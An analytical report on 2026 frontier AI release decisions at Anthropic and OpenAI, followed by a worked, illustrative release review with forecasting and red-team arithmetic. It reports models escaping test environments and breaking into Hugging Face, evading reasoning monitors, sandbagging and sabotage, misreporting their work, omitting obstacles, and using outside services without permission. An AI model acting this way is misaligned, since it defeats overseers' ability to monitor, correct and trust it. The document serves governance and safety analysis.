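In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, mainly because it was so good at hacking. The company gave access only to a limited group of organisations that would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic wrote in the system card, the safety report published with the model, that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this restriction.

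Anthropic imposed one of the best-known restrictions on a frontier model without being required to by any threshold it had written in advance. That is to Anthropic's credit, since written criteria can miss a danger that somebody then has to notice. But because no rule requires the restriction, the company can drop it when a competitor releases something similar. Anthropic has not said who first proposed the restriction or whether anyone opposed it.

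Two months later, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to an October analysis in Lawfare. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A June executive order had asked for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare described the result as licensing in practice.

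Outsiders can't easily judge whether the government's decisions were good, because they don't know what criteria officials use. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Different parts of the government may also have different concerns. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the Pentagon affirmed its own ban on Mythos on 3 September, two months after the Commerce Department had let Anthropic restore its models.

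### The danger OpenAI could not rule out

The most complete record of a release decision is for OpenAI's Astra models. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, which it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before. Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and every earlier OpenAI model had been rated High or lower.

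OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says a model reaches the critical level of cyber capability if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of all severities in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

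OpenAI based its conclusion on a few days of internal tests and on expert opinion. It then paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. The company had not confirmed the danger when it took these steps, whereas engineers before the Challenger launch had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans to delay the release. By this account, the government did not ask for the delay. But after what happened to Anthropic in June, OpenAI had good reason to keep officials informed.

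*OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the OpenAI safety researcher Boaz Barak as being proud that the company was "erring on the side of caution". Not everyone thought the decision was timely. The same article points out that OpenAI's test agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks, once breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI had deliberately lowered the safeguards in those tests.

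The August threshold slowed Astra's development and release, but the two-week pause in reinforcement learning that summer was a response not to the threshold but to the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI admitted that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

One of the new rules also puts the burden of proof on people who want to continue. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

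### From warning to release in 27 days

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

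Experts then had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It built a web page that could break out of the browser and run commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

In the same announcement, OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI had also built a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, which gave models very hard tasks and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

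These comparisons show that Astra was better protected than its predecessor, but not whether it was safe enough. Astra was also much more capable, so each successful jailbreak could do more damage. The model still complied with 8.5% of the jailbreak requests, although OpenAI had other filters to catch some of the resulting responses. The company published no figure for the remaining risk or for the maximum it would accept.

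OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. Customers in OpenAI's security programme, Daybreak, got access first and paying users were to follow, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

OpenAI's framework allows the company to release a model rated Critical once safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. This is less strict than the description in Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), which in December 2025 called Critical the level "at which models are unsafe to be released publicly". Astra's Critical rating meant that it needed stronger protection, but people still had to judge whether the protection was strong enough. OpenAI's announcements do not say who made that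 judgment or what the Safety Advisory Group recommended.

OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Releasing a model with limits can avoid wrongly withholding it from everyone, but still wrongly block many individual uses, as when a filter stops a hospital's engineer from testing her own network.

### Bad news in the system card

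One of OpenAI's safeguards was monitoring the reasoning that Astra writes down while it works. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that this monitoring had become less reliable. Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the internal monitors while carrying out sabotage.

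OpenAI's main reply was that Astra misbehaved less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This is good evidence if the monitors detected most of the misbehaviour and Astra did not detect that it was in a simulation. A model that was better at hiding misbehaviour would also receive fewer flags. OpenAI had no sign that Astra was hiding misbehaviour unprompted, but the two findings needed to be weighed together.

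OpenAI added to the card's discussion of these limits on 9 September, six days after the release. It explained how the Hugging Face test related to Astra's training, and cautioned that an absence of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings. The company deserves some credit for publishing the correction. But a decision red team should raise this kind of caveat before a launch, when it can still affect the decision, and the executives may have heard it in private.

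### The model OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was scrapping the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch within days or weeks. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

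News outlets disagreed about whether this was a cancellation. An Associated Press story in Japan Today, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called it a delay and quoted Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". CBS News, in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, said more neutrally that the company had chosen not to release it. "Cancelled" fits best, since the Journal reported that OpenAI would work on the safety of future models instead, and the company's next Astra release was GPT-6.2.

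OpenAI's safety review changed a launch that was already scheduled, so by the standard in the previous section it was not a ritual on this occasion. The company also gave up something customers would have wanted, because the model the review stopped was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks without help.

It is less clear how much disagreement there was. The researchers may have objected while colleagues pushed for the launch, which would be authentic dissent of the kind that helped groups in Nemeth's experiments. Or everyone may have seen the same poor test results and agreed. The published accounts do not name the researchers or the person who made the decision. They also omit the test scores and whether OpenAI had set the "bar" before seeing them.

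GPT-6.1 Astra was easier to give up than GPT-6 Astra would have been. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before the cancellation (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Customers could therefore keep using a model that was less than a month old. In the break-even formula, this made the loss from a false no-go low, so a fairly small risk was enough to justify holding the model back.

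The timing was also bad for announcing a model that used outside services without permission. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. The day after the cancellation, OpenAI's president was due at a White House meeting on AI with other executives, and its chief executive was due to address the company's developer conference. The test results may have been enough to cause the cancellation, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much political pressure contributed.

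### A similar fault in the next release

OpenAI continued to release other models. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 26 October, covers GPT-6.1 Terra. On 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released with a High rating for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research.

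According to the system card's summary, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both models were easier to jailbreak, and OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests they would refuse.

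An agent that fails to mention a known obstacle is misleading the user about its work, and misleading users in this way was one of OpenAI's two reasons for dropping GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI could still have been right both to drop that model and to release GPT-6.2, since the fault may have been milder in GPT-6.2, or GPT-6.1's tendency to act without permission may have mattered more. OpenAI may also have lowered its standard. To judge such decisions, outsiders need to know how serious the fault was in each model.

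OpenAI could resolve much of this by publishing GPT-6.1 Astra's results on the tests it used for GPT-6.2. It has no commercial reason to hide the weaknesses of a model it will never sell, although the results might help people find similar weaknesses in related models. Even matching scores would leave some doubt, according to Mowshowitz, who argues that as models get better at recognising tests, a newer model with the same score is probably less trustworthy than the older one.

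### Competition and stock-market plans

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the same week that Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their leading models, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Constellation Research thought OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals' pace of releases. Anyone who wanted another week of testing would have had to ask for it while competitors were launching. However, there is no direct evidence that competition shortened the review of Astra, and OpenAI had just delayed the model.

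OpenAI showed signs of haste in presenting the model. Fortune (2026) reported that the company published its launch announcement late, then republished it with different test results that seemed to favour Astra. Some figures kept changing afterwards. OpenAI told Fortune that it cared deeply about getting evaluations right and that most of them vary by a few percentage points. Fortune was describing performance figures, so the changes provide little evidence about the safety tests.

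OpenAI and Anthropic were also both preparing to sell shares on the stock market when they took opposite positions on slowing down in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its work days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to carry on. A planned share sale gives executives a reason to show growth, but it also makes a public disaster more expensive, so it could push a release decision either way. Two companies with similar plans chose differently, which suggests that the planned sales did not determine either choice.

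### Who puts the evidence together at OpenAI

The most direct evidence that commercial plans affected safety staff is a Financial Times report that OpenAI broke up its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. According to the newspaper, OpenAI called the change streamlining ahead of its share sale. OpenAI denies disbanding the team, and told the news site TNW that it had research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain.

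The two accounts disagree mostly about whether the people who now assess catastrophic risks at OpenAI still count as a team. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out that OpenAI does not dispute the main change, which was to assign each type of risk to senior staff in existing teams. TNW also admits it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing its original article.

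For a release decision, it matters more whether anyone outside the launch team sees all the evidence. Specialists who work alongside the engineers may notice problems earlier, and TNW acknowledges that people can file warnings with a central team and then forget them. But a hacking specialist and a monitoring specialist can each find a model acceptable even though it is dangerous because it both hacks well and is hard to monitor. GPT-6 Astra had both properties. Jain and the Safety Advisory Group are the obvious people to make that connection, but nothing public shows how they did it.

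The August slowdown came about a week after the reported break-up, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra two months after the break-up. So the reorganisation did not stop OpenAI from holding models back. It could still have weakened reviews that ended in a release, which are harder to examine.

### What held the models back

The table sets out the likely causes of each decision. It leaves out GPT-5.6, whose initial limits came from a government request.

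| Decision | Written threshold | Evidence about the model | Objections from staff | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, April | Not required, according to Anthropic | Strong hacking ability | None reported | Not known |
| Anthropic withdraws two models, June | Not known | Not disclosed | None reported | Decisive: US export controls |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks, summer | No clear role | An actual break-in by other models | None reported | Probable: the break-in harmed another company |
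| OpenAI slows Astra, August | Yes | Tests and expert opinion | None reported | No known request; OpenAI told the White House |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, September | None published | Two faults worse than in the previous model | Yes, from unnamed researchers | Possible: recent incidents and a White House meeting |

The most common cause of these decisions is evidence about what models could do or had done. Only the August decision clearly followed from a written threshold, and only the September decision involved reported objections from staff. Companies rarely announce that their staff disagreed, so "none reported" doesn't mean that reviewers agreed.

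No company appears to have reported using a pre-mortem, an assigned devil's advocate or a structured debate in any of these decisions. OpenAI's announcements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September describe tests, expert assessments, and red teams that attacked the model and its safeguards, but none of those three techniques. Staff may still have used them, since a pre-mortem can take 20 minutes and a company would have little reason to mention one publicly. These cases therefore provide no evidence on whether the techniques work.

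A pre-mortem on OpenAI's test environments might have raised the possibility that agents would break out and attack another company, months before some did. A debate about GPT-6 Astra could have focused on whether a model that was better at hiding its reasoning really misbehaved less. Both suggestions, however, are made with hindsight.

### The objections nobody hears about

Cancelled releases are a poor guide to how often companies listen to their safety staff. Companies announce cancellations, but when they overrule a concern, the public usually learns of it only through a leak, a lawsuit or an accident.

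Suppose staff raise serious concerns about 20 launches. The company holds back five of the models and announces each decision. It overrules the concerns about the other 15, and a newspaper reports one of those cases. The public sees six cases, and the company listened in five of them (83%), although it listened in only 25% of all 20.

These numbers are invented, and the real gap could be smaller. Some overruled concerns are mistaken, and a company may address others with a safeguard it never mentions. Companies drop some models early, before customers hear of them, so the public record also leaves out some decisions not to release. GPT-6.1 Astra became news partly because OpenAI cancelled it so close to launch.

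Company announcements alone would give the impression that organisations heed good warnings. Accidents such as Challenger distort the record in the opposite direction, because they draw attention to correct warnings that were ignored.

A company could correct much of this by including the same few facts in every system card, without naming anyone: how many reviewers advised against the release, their main reasons, and how the decision-maker answered them. It should publish the count even when it is zero, because the figures are useful only if publishing them doesn't depend on how the decision turned out. Reviewers might then feel pressure to keep the count low, so embedded assessors should be able to check the published number against internal records and ask reviewers privately whether it is right.

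## A worked release review with numbers

This section follows an invented model called Heron, which is strong at hacking, through a three-week review. Every figure about Heron, its reviewers and its costs is illustrative. The example shows how the steps and the arithmetic fit together. Nobody has tested the whole sequence, so the example is not evidence that companies using it would make better decisions.

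### Who does what in three weeks

Before the review starts, staff have drafted the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report. The company has written its release criteria but has not announced a launch date, so it still has time for a six-week remedy. The review chair works outside the launch team and reports to a board committee.

| Days (illustrative) | Step, and who does it | Document | What it could change |
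|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The chair freezes the release criteria and the version of Heron under review | Signed criteria, including the break-even point | Whether the review can start |
| 2 | An analyst outside the launch team estimates the base rate | One page, with a broad and a narrow reference class | The reviewers' starting point |
| 3–4 | Seven reviewers forecast privately, talk, and forecast again | Both sets of forecasts, without names | The estimated risk; the red teams' questions |
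| 5 | Reviewers, launch team and internal users hold a pre-mortem | Possible causes of failure, each with a check | The red teams' targets; the launch date |
| 6–15 | One red team attacks Heron, and another attacks the safety case | Findings, recent catch rates and open defeaters | The estimated risk; the safeguards |
| 16–17 | Two sides debate in front of the executive | Two short arguments, and the executive's probability before and after | Which disputed claim an outsider checks |
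| 18–19 | The analyst compares releasing, waiting and cancelling | One page of costs | The launch date; who gets access |
| 20 | The executive answers each serious objection | Dissent file | Conditions on the release |
| 21 | The executive decides | Decision journal entry | What the company checks after launch |

The pre-mortem comes first so that the red teams can test the possible causes of failure it identifies. The reviewers make their forecasts before the red teams report because the analyst will later adjust those forecasts for the red teams' findings, which would be counted twice if the reviewers already knew them.

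Heron's criteria use the 5% break-even point from earlier sections, where a false go is 19 times as costly as a false no-go.

### Forecast alone, then talk

On day 3, each reviewer writes down the probability that a public release of Heron would lead to a severe incident within a year, with reasons and the lowest and highest values they find plausible. The chair shows everyone the forecasts without names. The next day, the reviewers discuss the forecasts and why they might be wrong, then privately forecast again.

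These steps follow the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a variant of the Delphi method. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) describe the protocol in detail in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, a guide for people who run trials of treatments for rare diseases, recommends hiding the names so that seniority and reputation have less influence.

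People should forecast before they talk because discussion doesn't reliably make estimates more accurate. In *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát, 2020), 4,000 people estimated unknown numbers in groups of 20. Half the groups chatted for three minutes, while members of the other half saw only each other's estimates. Chatting made a group's average more accurate 69% of the time when most first estimates were on the same side of the average as the truth, but only 40% of the time when most were on the other side. Talkative people had more influence, but they were hardly more accurate than anyone else. A review committee can't know in advance which side the truth is on, so it should at least record each member's forecast before discussion starts.

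Discussion is still useful, because people can exchange reasons as well as numbers. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), the average of four small groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of 5,180 individual answers. Accuracy also depends on how the first estimates are distributed. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that giving a few people more influence reduced error when the first estimates had a long tail of high values, and increased it when they did not.

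Heron's first forecasts have such a tail: 1%, 2%, 4%, 5%, 6%, 10% and 30%. The reviewer who said 30% had noticed that the misuse filter did not read uploaded files. Engineers can fix this in two days, but the other reviewers now wonder what else the filter misses. The second forecasts are 3%, 5%, 6%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 25%.

A mistake in a document that everybody reads can do more damage than one reviewer's misreading. In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026), 600 people in groups of four estimated a room's temperature over 25 rounds. The researchers added small errors to the estimates that group members saw from each other. Groups spent more rounds clustered around a wrong answer when everyone saw the same errors in a shared record than when each person saw different errors. A second analyst should therefore check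 the base-rate page and the list of forecasts before the chair sends them out.

The reviewers should answer only a few questions. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used the IDEA protocol to estimate how AI changes the risk of cyberattacks. One ransomware model required 50 estimates from each expert, and the process took weeks or months.

### From seven forecasts to one

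The analyst needs to combine the seven forecasts into a single starting probability. One option is the median, which is the middle forecast. Another is the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate it, the analyst converts each probability to odds, multiplies the seven odds together, takes the seventh root and converts the result back to a probability. The table also shows the results if the most relaxed reviewer had said 0.01% instead of 3%.

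| Method (illustrative forecasts) | Lowest forecast 3% | Lowest forecast 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Averaged odds | 8.2% | 3.8% |
| Plain average | 9.9% | 9.4% |

The choice hardly matters with the actual forecasts. But if the company averaged the odds, a single extremely confident reviewer could bring Heron below the 5% break-even point. That would be right if the reviewer had strong private evidence, but dangerous if they were just overconfident.

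No method of combining forecasts is clearly the most accurate in tests. In *ForecastBench* (2024), which tests AI forecasters, the median had a Brier score of 0.197 and averaged odds had 0.194, but the difference was well within the margin of error. Hanea and colleagues compared 21 methods on forecasts by people. The median and the plain average ranked near the bottom and averaged odds in the middle, but the scores were close together. One of the best methods pushed the average towards 0% or 100%, whichever was nearer. This works when groups are usually on the right side of 50%, but it would lower an 8% estimate of the risk of disaster just because it was below 50%.

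Weighting forecasters by their past accuracy may help more. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested how often a pair of AI forecasters did at least as well as a third forecaster that was better than either. This happened for 6% of pairs with a plain average, 5% with averaged odds, and 28% with weights learned from past forecasts. But each comparison had more than 1,000 questions, and a company that makes six forecasts per launch would need decades to collect that many.

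*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that the right method also depends on why the forecasts differ. If one reviewer has the right picture of the danger and nobody knows which, the plain average is correct. If all seven are interpreting the same evidence, averaging the odds can be correct. Multiplying the odds without taking the root is right only if each reviewer has independent evidence. Heron's reviewers have all read the same Safeguards Report, so multiplying their odds would count that report seven times.

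The company should choose a method for combining the forecasts before anyone makes one, for the same reason that it fixes its release criteria early. Heron's company uses the median, because no single reviewer can move it far. The drawback is that the median would still be 8% if the most worried reviewer had forecast 90%, while the plain average would rise to 19%. The executive should therefore see all seven forecasts, and the chair should investigate whenever the median and the plain average fall on opposite sides of the break-even point.

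### How much a clean red-team report is worth

After ten days, the model red team reports finding nothing. To see what this means, imagine 1,000 models like Heron. If the risk is 8%, 80 are dangerous, meaning that releasing any one of them would lead to a severe incident, and the other 920 are safe.

Suppose this red team finds a real fault in 60% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm about 10% of safe ones. It would clear 32 of the dangerous models and 828 of the safe ones, so a model it cleared would have a 3.7% chance of being dangerous (32 out of 860). If it found a real fault in only 20% of dangerous models, it would clear 64 of them, and the chance would be 7.2% (64 out of 892).

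| Red team (illustrative) | Risk after a clean report | Risk after it reports a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Finds 60% of real faults, 10% false alarms | 3.7% | 34% |
| Finds 20% of real faults, 10% false alarms | 7.2% | 15% |
| Finds 90% of real faults, 85% false alarms | 5.5% | 8.4% |

Only the first team's clean report brings Heron below 5%, although all three teams could have written the same report. The executive can't interpret a clean report without knowing the team's catch rate, which the company has to measure with planted faults, as described in the section on red teams.

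The third team finds the most faults, but its reports are weak evidence because it also objects to most safe models. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes this point more generally. A clean report multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by the share of dangerous models the team would clear, divided by the share of safe models it would clear. This ratio is 0.4 / 0.9, or 0.44, for the first team and 0.8 / 0.9, or 0.89, for the second. Kaur, who works at the security company APIsec, therefore argues that attack success rate is the wrong measure of a red team.

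The same calculation shows that automated tests are good evidence about common faults but poor evidence about rare ones. Kaur takes a set of 520 harmful prompts and compares a dangerous model with one that fails half as often. If the dangerous model would fail one prompt in 100, a run without failures divides the odds of danger by almost 14. If it would fail one in 1,000, the same run divides the odds by only about 1.3, which would lower Heron's probability of being dangerous from 8% to 6.3%.

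### What four more weeks would buy

A clean report makes people more confident in Heron without making it safer, because further testing reduces the risk only if it finds faults and the company fixes them. Suppose four more weeks of attacks would find 46% of the dangerous faults the red team missed, and engineers would fix all the faults found. The risk would then fall by 46%, from 3.7% to 2.0%.

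Suppose the four weeks would cost $50 million in lost sales and staff time. Waiting is worthwhile if 1.7% of the harm from a severe incident is more than $50 million, so the harm has to exceed $50 million / 0.017, or about $2.9 billion. The executive only needs to judge whether the harm would be above or below that figure.

If the company bore only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits, fines and lost customers, its own break-even point would be ten times as high, about $29 billion. The next table assumes that an incident would cause $6 billion of harm. Under the criteria, a false go is 19 times as costly as a false no-go, so a false no-go would cost about $316 million.

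| Option (illustrative) | Cost of waiting or cancelling | Expected harm | Total for everyone | Total for a company that bears a tenth of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | $0 | $222 million | $222 million | $22 million |
| Wait four weeks | $50 million | $120 million | $170 million | $62 million |
| Cancel | $304 million | $0 | $304 million | $304 million |

Heron's 3.7% risk is below the 5% break-even point, so releasing it is better than cancelling it. But waiting is better still when everyone's losses count. A company that checks only whether a model has met its release criteria could miss the benefit of waiting, because the break-even point comes from comparing release with never releasing.

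The company could delay only the public release and give Heron to vetted users on time, which might recover $20 million of the $50 million. If those users added almost no risk, this partial delay would be worthwhile once the harm exceeded about $1.8 billion.

Four weeks is also an arbitrary length. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a rule for when to stop testing. The rule builds on a method for estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist sees belongs to a new species. In the simplest version, if 12 kinds of failure have each appeared exactly once in 2,000 test sessions, the chance that the next session produces a new kind is about 12 in 2,000, or 0.6%.

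Li and colleagues calculate an upper limit on this chance that remains valid however often the developer checks it. Ordinary limits don't remain valid under repeated checking, because someone who checks every day can stop on a day when the limit happens to be too low. Heron's company could end the delay early if the limit fell below a level it had set in advance. But the rule covers only how often new failures appear, not how serious they are. It also requires test sessions that resemble real use or differ from it in known ways, which may not be possible if attackers behave in ways nobody has anticipated.

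### When the company and the public disagree

If the harm would be between $2.9 billion and $29 billion, waiting is worth the cost for society but not for a company that bears a tenth of the harm. The executive could have accurate forecasts, an excellent red team and an honest debate, and still release Heron too early because doing so saves the company $40 million. Liability laws, fines or compulsory insurance could change that by making the company bear more of the harm. In Heron's case, the company would have to bear about half of it for waiting to be worth the cost.

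Liability works less well for the largest harms. A company can't pay more than it is worth, so once the damage exceeds that amount, the share it pays shrinks as the damage grows.

A longer delay is not always in the public's interest. If hospitals and other users would lose another $100 million by getting Heron's help four weeks later, the full cost of waiting would be $150 million. Waiting would then be justified only if the harm exceeded $8.8 billion, so at $6 billion the company would be right to release now. Lost sales can also overstate the cost to society, because customers may buy from a competitor instead. The analyst should list these effects separately, since a company will notice its own losses first.

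### What the calculation leaves out

The result depends heavily on the 1.7-point cut in risk, which nobody can measure. If four more weeks of testing cut the risk by only 0.5 points, the harm would have to exceed $10 billion to justify the delay. The analyst should show the result for several values chosen by someone outside the launch team.

A single figure for harm also doesn't show how much of it comes from the worst outcomes. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes increasingly detailed methods, from naming the worst case to showing the probability of each level of harm and how certain the analysts are. Suppose that, of the 1.7 percentage points, 1.5 come from incidents costing $1 billion, 0.19 from incidents costing $10 billion and 0.01 from a disaster costing $1 trillion. The delay then prevents $15 million, $19 million and $100 million of expected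 harm, respectively. About three-quarters of the benefit comes from the disaster, the outcome the company knows least about.

Some harms can't sensibly be priced. Governments put a value on preventing a death when they decide whether to build a safer road, and a company could do the same for a small number of deaths. A price for a pandemic is much harder to defend, and a price for human extinction would make the calculation useless. If the harm is large enough, even a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk justifies any delay, so no model would ever be released. But if the company leaves such harms out, the calculation gives them no weight.

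A company can avoid both results if its release criteria set a maximum probability for the worst outcomes that no amount of revenue can override. It would use prices only to choose between options that stay below that maximum. People still have to judge whether a model stays below it, and test results alone can't establish that an extremely rare disaster is rare enough.

In this example, the executive gives Heron to vetted users on schedule and delays the public release by four weeks. The journal entry records the 3.7%, the $6 billion and the 1.7 points so a later reviewer can see which assumption was wrong.

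### Checking the review itself

The 60% catch rate for Heron's red team comes from a recent test in which it found six of ten planted faults. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88% (the 95% confidence interval), so Heron's risk after the clean report could be from about 1% to 7%. If the team had found 24 of 40, the risk range would be 2.3% to 5.2%. A company should combine results from several reviews to narrow the range. It should also treat the rate as optimistic, because real faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

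Someone outside the review should plant the faults in copies of the models and reports and keep a sealed list of them. That person opens the list on day 15, before the analyst updates the risk estimate, so that nobody mistakes a planted fault for a real one. The company should also plant errors in the evidence to measure how many the decision red team catches.

The chair should also record which steps changed something and what they changed. The section on rituals suggested that a board start asking questions after ten reviews in a row without a change. Counting changes for each step is more useful, because if the red team often prompts changes, the board can miss that the pre-mortem has never altered a test plan. The company can then investigate any such step and repair or drop it. If the recorded changes always add restrictions and never remove any, the reviewers may not be looking for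 false no-gos.

Finally, someone from outside the company should read the dissent file and the private forecasts. An embedded assessor could do this if the contract allows private conversations with reviewers. The reader checks whether each of the executive's answers addresses the objection and matches the raw test results. The forecasts help reveal objections that never reached the file. For example, one of Heron's reviewers still put the risk at 25% after the discussion. If the file contains nothing from her, the reader should ask her why.

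The reader should report directly to the board committee and check a year later what happened to the people who objected. If several have lost responsibilities or left, the next dissent file will probably be shorter, and the board shouldn't take that as a sign that the models have become safer.
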